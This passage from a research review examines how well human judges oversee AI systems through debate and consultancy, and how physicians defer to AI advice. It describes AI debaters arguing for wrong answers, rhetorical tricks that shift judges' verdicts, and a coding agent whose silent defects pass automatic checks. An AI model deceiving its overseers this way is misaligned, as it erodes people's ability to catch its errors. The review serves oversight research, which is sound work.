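In the final test, which covered 47 questions and 953 verdicts, the non-experts were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. With no arguments to read, they scored 60% on a separate batch of 24 questions. Since they hadn't read the stories, the ten points above chance presumably came from clues in the wording of the questions and answers.

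Debate recovered 97% of the gap if expert accuracy is taken to be the 89% scored by readers of the full text. But Khan and colleagues consider 89% a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. If experts would have scored 100% on those questions, debate recovered 70% of the gap.

The researchers also read every case in which a judge picked the wrong answer and recorded what contributed to the mistake. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the correct answer had used evidence poorly. A judge had misread or overlooked something in 25%, and faulty logic contributed to only 2%. The judges' reasoning was therefore rarely the problem, which makes them suitable for testing what debate can do under good conditions. But the nine people who failed the filter did not take part in the final test, and they may be more like the people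 another study would recruit from a platform.

### The same judges on computer programs

A research group at New York University later used some of these judges in a harder test of debate. Judges in the story debates lacked only the text, and the group wanted to know whether debate still works when judges don't understand the subject. It therefore chose people with no programming experience and asked them about code.

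Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs. One was the correct output, and the other was a plausible wrong one generated by GPT-4. The judge took part in a debate or a consultancy about the two outputs and could also search the web. A programmer could have worked out the answer from what was on the screen.

The group ran two pilots with five judges each. Every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, so each pilot produced ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used fairly easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus.

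Ten debates are too few to measure the judges' accuracy precisely. If the judges had been right in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from 44% to 97%, and that assumes the ten verdicts were independent, even though they covered only four questions. But the pilots only had to show whether the set-up was worth scaling up, and consultancy served as the check. If non-programmers have to rely on what the AI system tells them, a consultant with a wrong answer should often fool them, and their accuracy should be low.

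Their accuracy was high. The models argued too weakly for the wrong output on the easy programs and made too many mistakes on both sides on the harder ones. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help whenever its instructions hinted at lying, so the group removed those hints. The group then gave the dishonest side a falsified step-by-step record of what the program does, to help it argue more concretely, but the arguments improved only slightly.

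The group dropped the design and did not count the outcome against debate, because an experiment can't show that debate protects laypeople from deception if the AI system can't deceive them. This seems right, and it qualifies the case for recruiting laypeople, because a less knowledgeable judge widens the gap only if the AI system is competent enough to take advantage of it. The group thought that AI companies might be able to run the experiment, since they may have models without the training that makes them refuse and can afford to train debaters at scale. Models have become much more capable since then, which should reduce the number of accidental mistakes but won't necessarily stop the refusals.

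The judges hardly used the search box, visiting an average of 0.95 websites in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second. One reader of the group's account found this puzzling and suggested the obvious tactic of asking both AI systems what to look up to check their claims. An AI system can't change established facts, however persuasive it is. The reader also wanted to know more about how the group had selected the judges, and doubted that they were representative of the people who would judge debates between superintelligent systems.

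The objection has some merit. These judges had shown that they could weigh arguments about stories, where a program checked every quotation against the text. In a survey during the earlier study, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Judges with that habit may not think to search the web when they see code they can't read, or may not know what to search for. Searching would not necessarily have helped them, since the GPQA non-experts had half an hour and full web access and still scored 34%. But basic facts about a programming language are much easier to find than answers to Google-proof questions.

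In subject knowledge and general skill, the judges in the pilots come closest to the skilled layperson, since they knew no programming but had plenty of practice in judging. Someone who hires non-programmers straight from a platform, or physicists, many of whom can program, should not expect the same results.

### Recruitment in the main human studies

Researchers had much more control over who took part in some studies than in others. The studies in the table used different questions, so readers cannot rank the groups by the accuracies in the last column.

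| Study | Recruitment, education and pay | Screening and subject knowledge | Time and tools | Unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Highly skilled specialists from other fields | Questions outside their own field | Over 30 minutes a question on average; unrestricted web access | 34% (guessing: 25%) |
| Khan and colleagues | 30 workers through Pareto, reduced to 21; $35 an hour; no educational requirement | Fluent English, general reasoning, agreement with other judges, quality of explanations; story withheld | Up to 900 words of argument, with checked quotations | 60% (guessing: 50%) |
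| New York University pilots | Five judges per pilot, from the pool of Khan and colleagues | No programming experience | AI arguments and a web search box | None: debate and consultancy only |
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 192 people through the platform Prolific; £18.16 each; no educational requirement | Approval rate of at least 97% on earlier tasks, comprehension questions; a first guess before any help | About 7 minutes a question; a chatbot but no outside sources | 55% (guessing: 50%) |
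| Michael and colleagues | Mostly members of a university debate team | Story withheld | AI or human arguments with short quotations | Opening estimates mostly between 45% and 55% |
| Bowman and colleagues | Ten people through Surge AI, five per task | Top scorer on each task excluded | Chat with a model; five minutes a question in the reading task | 57% on exam questions, 49% on timed reading, without the top scorers |
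| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts | Little-known scientific and technological topics; about half began with a false belief | A debate or a single consultant's case | 41.3% before debates, 51.3% before consultancies (guessing: 50%) |

The most important omission is the participants' education. Neither Khan and colleagues nor *Confirmation bias* lists a level of education among the recruitment criteria, so the non-experts in either study could include people with doctorates. Asking each participant for their highest degree and its subject would take less than a minute.

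Some studies offered four answers and others two, so their accuracies also have to be corrected for chance before they can be compared. The 55% in *Confirmation bias* corresponds to a k of 0.10, close to the 0.12 for the GPQA non-experts. The GPQA non-experts had advanced training, half an hour and access to the web, while those in *Confirmation bias* were platform workers making a first guess. Their scores are close because both sets of researchers chose questions that would be hard for their participants. Unaided accuracy depends at least as much on the questions as on the participants, so a low figure doesn't show that a study recruited unskilled people.

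The 60% in Khan and colleagues' study corresponds to a k of 0.20, the highest of the three, although those judges cannot have known anything about the stories. In that study, k measures how well people guess from the wording. Even a group with no knowledge should therefore be tested unaided.

### Making everyone a layperson with Lojban

Researchers can also choose a subject that hardly anyone has studied, so that it matters much less whom they recruit. Recchia and colleagues did this with Lojban, a constructed language. Each of their 48 questions shows two versions of a sentence, and the task is to pick the grammatical one. One program generated the correct sentence at random, and a second program that analyses Lojban grammar confirmed that it was grammatical. The wrong version has the same words in a scrambled order.

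Chemists, lawyers and people who left school at sixteen would almost all start out equally ignorant of Lojban. If chemists judged debates about Lojban sentences better than school-leavers did, the reason would have to be general skill. Withholding a story also makes judges equally ignorant, but they could catch up quickly by reading it. Judges given a Lojban grammar book would take longer because they would still have to learn the language, which is closer to the position of someone supervising an AI system with more expertise.

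The equality is not perfect, because linguists and logicians may find a rule-based language easier to reason about. The researchers would also have to restrict web access, because a judge could paste both sentences into a program like the one that confirmed the correct ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI system has to be good at Lojban. Recchia and colleagues had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write an argument for both answers to every question, 192 in all. Two experienced Lojban speakers, one of whom had chaired the committee that defines the language, reviewed the arguments and agreed that 1,102 of the 1,938 sentences (57%) were flawed. On surgery questions, where the models also argued for both answers, reviewers agreed that 25% of the sentences were flawed. The models often made mistakes about Lojban even when arguing for the correct answer, much like the debaters in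 the second programming pilot. Newer models may argue better, and researchers can check this with expert reviewers before recruiting judges.

An obscure subject can also leave the right answer in doubt. The second reviewer challenged 18 of the 48 questions, saying that both versions broke a rule of sentence construction. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were still clearly better. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) presented *FindTheFlaws* at a conference, they counted 120 of the 192 arguments as reliable, which is the number left without those 18 questions.

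In *Confirmation bias*, each participant answered one question each on Lojban grammar, medicine, contract law and evidence law, so a doctor or a lawyer in the group would have had an advantage on at most half of the questions. The mixture also makes up for a limitation of Lojban. Judges have no everyday knowledge to apply to two strings of unfamiliar words, so they can only check whether the arguments are consistent. When the argument is about a contract, they can also ask whether the outcome sounds reasonable. Most real supervisors will be able to check more than consistency.

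## Which judges do better within the same study

Judges in the same experiment face similar questions and the same AI system, so researchers can check what the more accurate judges have in common, such as a good score on a reasoning test, experience of the subject or confidence in their verdicts.

### Numeracy and reasoning tests

The first study in *Confirmation bias* gave its 192 judges four tests of reasoning. Before the tests, each judge answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, and could consult GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each judge's four, and told the judges that the model was right most of the time but not always.

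Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by copying the model, which scored 75% alone. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments seemed to help on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

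The tests came afterwards, without AI help:

| Test | Example | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | A fifth of the mushrooms in a forest are red. One in five red ones is poisonous, and one in twenty of the rest. What share of the poisonous ones are red? (Half) | 0.25 |
| Syllogistic reasoning | If all animals have hair and carpets have hair, are carpets animals? (It doesn't follow) | 0.15 |
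| Cognitive reflection | A runner passes the person in second place. Which place is the runner in now? (Second, though "first" is tempting) | Not significant |
| Spatial puzzle | Put the moves of a block-pushing game in a working order | Not significant |

The correlation of 0.25 is weak, with numeracy accounting for about 6% of the variation in the judges' scores. With 192 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.38 for numeracy, and from just above zero to 0.29 for syllogistic reasoning. The cognitive reflection test has only four items, and its weaker result could be due to chance.

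When the researchers added the test scores to their regressions, numeracy no longer predicted anything. But those regressions mostly measured something other than numeracy's effect on the use of AI help. Several pooled each person's estimates from before and after the chat, and the first estimates were close to guesses, which would dilute any such effect. Another measured how far people moved towards the model's answer. The full regression on accuracy failed to converge, so the null result for accuracy depends on a simpler version.

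Numeracy scores may also reflect general ability or effort, since questions about contracts and grammar hardly involve numbers. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, and someone who rushes through a paid task will probably do badly on both the questions and the tests. The researchers acknowledge that commitment varies among people recruited this way. A numeracy test might therefore help select judges even if teaching them probability would not make them more accurate.

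### Four questions say little about one person

Four questions are a very short test of how well someone judges. A judge who would get 71% of similar questions right in the long run will get all four right about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time.

This luck hides correlations. Suppose that judges' true accuracies vary around 71% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

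1. On four equally hard questions, luck adds a standard deviation of √(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 4), or about 23 points.
2. The share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences is 10² ÷ (10² + 23²), or about 16%.
3. The correlation that a study observes is, on average, the true correlation multiplied by the square root of this share, which is 0.40.
4. A true correlation of 0.6 between numeracy and judging would therefore show up as about 0.24.

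So the reported 0.25 is compatible with a strong link, but that doesn't make the numeracy test any better for choosing judges. Luck in the judges' scores weakens the correlation, but on average it doesn't change how many more questions the numerate judges get right. In this example, scores have a total standard deviation of 25 points, so a correlation of 0.25 means that people one standard deviation above average in numeracy score about 6 points higher (0.25 × 25). About one person in six is that numerate, and a study that recruited people at that level could expect 77% instead of 71%, just ahead of the model. Given the uncertainty in the correlation, the gain could be from 3 to 9 points.

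### Forty-eight questions and twenty minutes of research

The second study in *Confirmation bias* measured each judge much better. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, choosing people who had been prompt, committed and cooperative in a short trial version. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For every question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Everyone earned $17.50 per question, and the last 39 could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

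Neither group beat GPT-4. Those with the research questions averaged 73% and those without them 74%. Another ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%. Research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who had already read the answer may have counted anything that supported part of it as support for the whole.

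The researchers asked people about their experience in medicine, law and constructed languages, and about their fluency in English. None of these predicted how much probability people gave to the correct answer. Among the last 39 people, those with native-level English did better, but this link did not appear in the whole group and may be due to chance.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The analysis recorded each kind of experience as yes or no, so it did not separate a little experience from a lot. It also measured the effect of medical experience across all four topics together. If medical experience had raised accuracy by 12 points on surgery questions alone, and surgery made up a quarter of the questions, average accuracy would have risen by only 3 points.

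The same feature makes the analysis a rough test of whether training in one field helps people judge questions in general, which is the main claim made for adjacent experts. The analysis found no sign that it does. But "experience" can mean much less training than a doctorate. The study also allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer passed the work to someone whose background may have been different.

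### When everyone reads the same AI answer

The freelancers' scores were similar, with a standard deviation of 6 points among those with the research questions and 4 points among those without. The researchers don't compare these figures with the spread expected from luck. If every judge had a 74% chance of being right on each question, luck alone would give their scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 48), or about 6.3 points. The scores therefore varied no more than they would have if all the judges were equally good.

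The 6.3-point benchmark is somewhat too high because questions vary in difficulty, and luck matters less on questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. For example, if judges were right 90% of the time on the 36 questions where GPT-4 was right and 26% of the time on the other 12, they would still average 74%, but luck would spread their scores by only 4.9 points. The 4-point spread in one group would still be below that, while the 6-point spread in the other would leave room for real differences of 3 or 4 points between judges.

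Reliance on GPT-4 probably explains the similarity. Anyone who accepts all 48 answers scores exactly 75%, whether they are a good judge or a bad one. Scores varied much more among the ten people who saw no AI answers, with a standard deviation of 12 points, about twice what luck alone would produce. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main groups. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of those freelancers.

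Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But if the pattern holds, it confirms that open consultancy makes groups of judges hard to compare, because experts and laypeople who both start from the AI system's answer may score about the same even if they would perform very differently alone.

### Self-rated expertise

In debates, judges have no single AI answer to copy. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people from Prolific each judge one AI debate about a short detective story the judge had not read. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick. That side wrote at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or kept returning to its opening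 facts. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

Judges rated their experience of judging debates and of taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the kind of trick they had seen. None of these ratings was associated with higher accuracy. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least. The difference is barely statistically significant and is one of several comparisons, so it isn't good evidence that mystery fans are worse judges.

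Any benefit of expertise may have been hard to detect in these debates. Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. Accuracy among those who explained their verdicts ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so it depended far more on the story than on any trait the researchers measured.

Expertise did matter in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each supervised an AI coding agent on six Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and question the agent. Self-rated Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

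The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and a correlation of 0.34 among 36 people could reflect a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. Two silent defects per person also provide little information. Sixteen participants caught one and missed the other, which is consistent both with everyone having the same 39% chance of catching each defect (about 17 expected) and with the chances differing between the three groups as reported (16 expected).

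Still, Python skill plausibly helped here even though other kinds of experience had not helped in the other two studies. The participants rated the very skill that the task required, and they could test the code themselves. A programmer who runs a function with an empty list finds out whether it fails, whatever the agent claims. The judges of the detective debates could not go back to the story, and legal experience doesn't help with Lojban. In terms of the model with k and q, the advanced programmers may have known more of the answers. Their success is evidence for using experts in the subject itself, but it doesn't show how a chemist or a historian would do, because everyone in the study could already program.

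### Confidence

Giving confident verdicts more weight helps only if confident judges are usually right, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, fewer than half of the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with whoever used a trick.

The programmers were just as poor at recognising their own failures. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had performed, but their average confidence on the next silent defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

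However, confidence was a better guide in Carro and colleagues' debates, where people who started out less confident also gained more. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all judges. Judges that confident should be wrong on at most one question in twenty, but these were wrong on about one in eight.

The difference probably depends in part on what made the judges confident. An argument that is convincing because it is true raises both confidence and accuracy, whereas a trick can raise confidence alone. Liu and colleagues had selected their manipulated debates in advance, keeping only those in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. Confidence may therefore be a useful guide to accuracy with today's ordinary debaters but not with debaters made more persuasive by training.

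Asking people how carefully they had checked worked better than asking how sure they were. The programmers rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on the silent defects they caught and 3.49 on those they missed. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves higher were not more thorough than those who rated themselves lower. The question can therefore help identify a judge's weaker verdicts, but it can't help choose between judges.

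### The two judges who were never wrong

The best evidence that some people judge debates much better than others comes from a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which 19 people took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science-fiction stories. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, they were right about equally often in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%), though the models of that time argued poorly.

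The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they decided between them. If every judge had a true accuracy of 84%, two judges chosen in advance would do this about 0.2% of the time (0.84^36). The chance of seeing such a record through luck is higher than that, because these two were picked out of 19 people for their scores.

The paper also reports that the top half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, but the average judge decided only about eight human debates. A judge with eight debates can reach 90% only by getting all of them right, and if all the judges were equally good, about a quarter would do that by luck.

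One of the researchers has since said that he and a colleague on the project were the two judges with perfect records. He thinks more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%. Neither judge had read the stories, so subject knowledge cannot explain their results. They may have had more general skill than the others, but they also had a personal stake in the study and knew how it was designed. The "correct" answer was whichever one the question writer had marked. The researchers explained this to everyone, but people who had worked with the question set for months would probably have had a better sense of what its writers meant.

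Good judges of this kind may be hard to recruit. People with similar qualifications, but without the same reasons to care about the result, might be no more accurate than ordinary judges.

### What the more accurate judges did

Verdicts differed in quality partly because of how judges went about the task. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 25% of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8% came from judges who changed their mind and immediately ended the debate. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations, which would help any group of judges.

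The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the extra time went into fixing the defect, so not all of it reflects more careful checking. The share of time they spent not typing is more informative. It was 62% when they caught a defect and 43% when they missed it, which would fit with more reading and thinking.

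In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, each of the 192 participants was given one question that GPT-3.5 had previously got wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time, so the participant only had to agree. Another 12 participants were right for reasons unrelated to good judging, such as already knowing the answer or clicking the wrong button. The remaining 40 had noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from the information it gave. So only about one in five of the 192 really detected the error, far fewer than the 72 correct answers suggest. The researchers also doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a more capable model that stayed consistent.

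Accuracy may also depend on what judges pay attention to. Liu and colleagues sorted the written explanations of 242 judges by the main reason given. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. The researchers suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help.

However, most of the judges who cited physical evidence did so in the two easiest stories. If every judge had matched the average accuracy for their story, those who cited physical evidence would still have been ahead by about 17 points, more than half of the 31-point gap. The rest comes mainly from a story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks pointed to the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many who were wrong had focused on an innocent colonel's large pockets. In the easiest story, 63% of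 the judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of the others.

Another problem with this result is that judges wrote their explanations after giving their verdicts. If the heel marks were the main argument against the real thief, anyone convinced by that side would probably mention them. Citing the marks may then be another way of reporting the correct verdict, so we can't conclude from the figures that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate. An experiment could test this by giving half the judges that instruction before they read the debate.

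The circumstances of a verdict sometimes mattered as much as who gave it. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference is as large as that between beginners and advanced programmers. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

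### Education and open-mindedness

These experiments have not properly tested whether a judge's level of education or open-mindedness predicts how well they do. Liu and colleagues recorded their judges' education and professional roles, but their analysis of expertise covers only the four self-ratings. They have published the anonymised responses, so others could compare judges by education, though this would detect only a large effect. If half of the 369 judges had a degree, the two halves would have to differ by about 15 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

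Psychologists define open-minded thinking as a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. It should matter here, because the freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them. None of the four tests in *Confirmation bias* measures it, and a person can solve syllogisms perfectly but still search only for pages that support their view.

The closest evidence concerns judges' existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared how people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but people with mainstream views benefited more. Debate also reduced overconfidence among the sceptics. A group's existing beliefs can therefore affect how well a method appears to work, even if its members are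 no better or worse at reasoning. A study comparing experts with laypeople would need to record these beliefs, because they may well differ between the two groups.

Any such test also needs enough verdicts. The table shows how much the scores of equally good judges would vary by chance alone if all questions were equally hard.

| Study | Verdicts per judge | Spread due to luck (standard deviation) |
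|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 50 points |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 | 35 points |
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 4 | 23 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | About 8 | 13 points |
| *Confirmation bias*, second study | 48 | 6 points |

A study that only tests whether educated people judge better on average can collect few verdicts per person if it recruits more people. Identifying individual good judges requires many verdicts from each one. If true accuracies vary by 10 points around 71%, each judge would have to answer about 80 questions before real differences accounted for four-fifths of the variation in scores.

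## Groups at different distances from a subject, judging AI advice

Researchers can compare possible judges more directly by showing the same AI advice to two groups with different training. Medicine suits such comparisons because it has experts in adjacent specialties. Emergency physicians, for example, often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists, who specialise in medical images. Medical researchers also study automation bias, a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. It was a known problem in aviation before it was known in hospitals.

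### Radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two, picked at random for each person, were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no detectable difference to accuracy.

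Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, but its other figures are enough to reconstruct them. About 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% accepted both, so the remaining 44% rejected one, which makes the average rejection rate about 50%. Adding 40 points puts radiologists' accuracy with right advice at about 90%. The same method works for the other physicians.

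| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Accuracy over all eight cases | 80% | 66% |
| Score for accepting all the advice | 75% | 75% |

The researchers counted an answer as correct if the physician accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, so the accuracies show how often each group accepted the advice. Radiologists accepted 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, while the other physicians accepted 75% and 62%. The other physicians would have scored higher by accepting everything. Radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong, as advanced programmers were in the coding-agent study, even though accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount from right to wrong advice in both groups.

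Gaube and colleagues write that physicians with less expertise were particularly inclined to agree with the advice, but by these figures that is true only of wrong advice. Over all eight cases, these physicians accepted about 72% of the suggestions and radiologists about 80%.

The scoring also gave physicians credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if the alternative they proposed was wrong too, so true accuracy with wrong advice was probably below the reported 50% and 38%.

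The paper calls physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both pieces of wrong advice, and concludes that individuals varied widely. With only two such cases per person, luck explains most of that variation. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would accept both, and 28% did. If every other physician had a 62% chance, 39% would accept both, and 42% did. The difference between the groups is more reliable because each group's average covers more than a hundred people.

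Physicians' opinions of the advice poorly predicted whether they followed it. Radiologists rated its quality about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI system, but they followed it just as often. Asking judges how much they trust an AI system may therefore reveal little about how much they defer to it.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate scores

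A group that follows advice more closely is more accurate when the advice is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Its average accuracy therefore depends on how often the researchers made the advice wrong, and a study that uses only right advice can't measure how much accuracy the group loses by following wrong advice.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave diagnostic advice to 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians. All of the advice was correct, and on some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported it. The internal and emergency physicians scored 87% when they had arrows and thought the advice came from an AI system, close to the 88% that radiologists scored when they had no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague.

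Anyone who agreed with all the advice would have scored 100%, so adjacent experts may have appeared to reach the level of specialists without judging the advice any better. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or they may just have made the advice more convincing, which would do harm when the advice was wrong. The researchers say they wanted to test an ideal case, and they expect that their participants would also have failed to dismiss wrong advice.

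The paper's claim that non-radiologists benefited more is also weak. Arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points and radiologists' by 3.4. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gains differ, and the researchers didn't test for a difference in their regression.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) included both kinds of advice. In the study, 27 radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

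The first two columns of figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The other columns show the average accuracy those figures imply for different shares of wrong suggestions. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the study, the average for inexperienced readers is 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or 61.7%.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Average if 5% are wrong | Average if 30% are wrong | Average if 50% are wrong |
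|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% | 61.7% | 49.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 53.1% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% | 71.3% | 63.9% |
| Someone who copies every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 95% | 70% | 50% |

The most experienced readers led the least experienced by less than 3 points when the suggestion was right and by 26 when it was wrong. The difference in average accuracy therefore grows from about 4 points to about 14 as the share of wrong suggestions rises from 5% to 50%, even though the readers' skills are unchanged. An oversight study that compared pools using a model that is nearly always right could easily suggest that training hardly matters, while the same two pools could look very different in ordinary consultancy.

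The last column is probably too pessimistic, because readers would trust a system less if it were wrong half the time. The three groups were also small, and all their members were radiologists, so the study compares levels of experience within one field rather than different fields.

Confidence may explain part of the result. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced readers rated the AI system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. Readers who believe the AI is that much better have good reason to defer to it, especially after it has made ten correct suggestions in a row.

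### Agreeing with a wrong answer without being misled

People sometimes agree with wrong advice because they would have made the same mistake on their own. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without an AI system. The system showed a wrong prediction in 120 of the assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final answer matched it in 93 of them (78%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without help, so the 78% can't be read as a deference rate. The pathologist had changed a right answer to match the system's in only the other 12.

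Physicians in the 2021 X-ray experiment always had advice when they gave a diagnosis, so an unknown share of the errors they made with wrong advice would have happened anyway. That share is probably larger for the internal and emergency physicians, who find X-rays harder to read. Their lower score may reflect less knowledge as well as more deference to the advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a measure that avoids this problem. It has two parts, each restricted to cases where the advice could change the outcome:

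- **Adopting right advice:** of the cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI system was right, the share in which the physician switched to its answer.
- **Resisting wrong advice:** of the cases where the physician was right at first and the AI system was wrong, the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians, all in dermatology, answer written questions alone and then see a language model's answer with sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. They resisted a wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The sources may have misled them, or physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more favourably.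 The study did not compare groups, but the adoption and resistance rates would work well for comparing adjacent experts with laypeople, because neither rate automatically rises when a group knows more of the answers.

A small study of brain scans comes closer to such a comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with AI help and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

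| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups did equally well on these scans without help, so the most experienced readers' advantage came from handling the wrong advice better. Oversight researchers want to isolate this kind of difference, but the study had only nine readers, or about three per group, and one credulous or stubborn person could account for much of the difference.

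### Physicians who commit to a diagnosis first

Deference was much weaker in a larger experiment on skin disease. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs to physicians from 39 countries. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians. Each physician ranked up to three possible diagnoses before seeing the AI system's suggestion. They could then make the suggestion their leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it.

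Dermatologists using an AI system that was right 47% of the time improved from 27% to 36% correct in their leading diagnoses of the eight main diseases, and primary-care physicians improved from 13% to 22%. Both groups gained nine percentage points, but the paper also describes these gains as relative improvements of 33% and 69%, which makes the primary-care physicians appear to have benefited twice as much.

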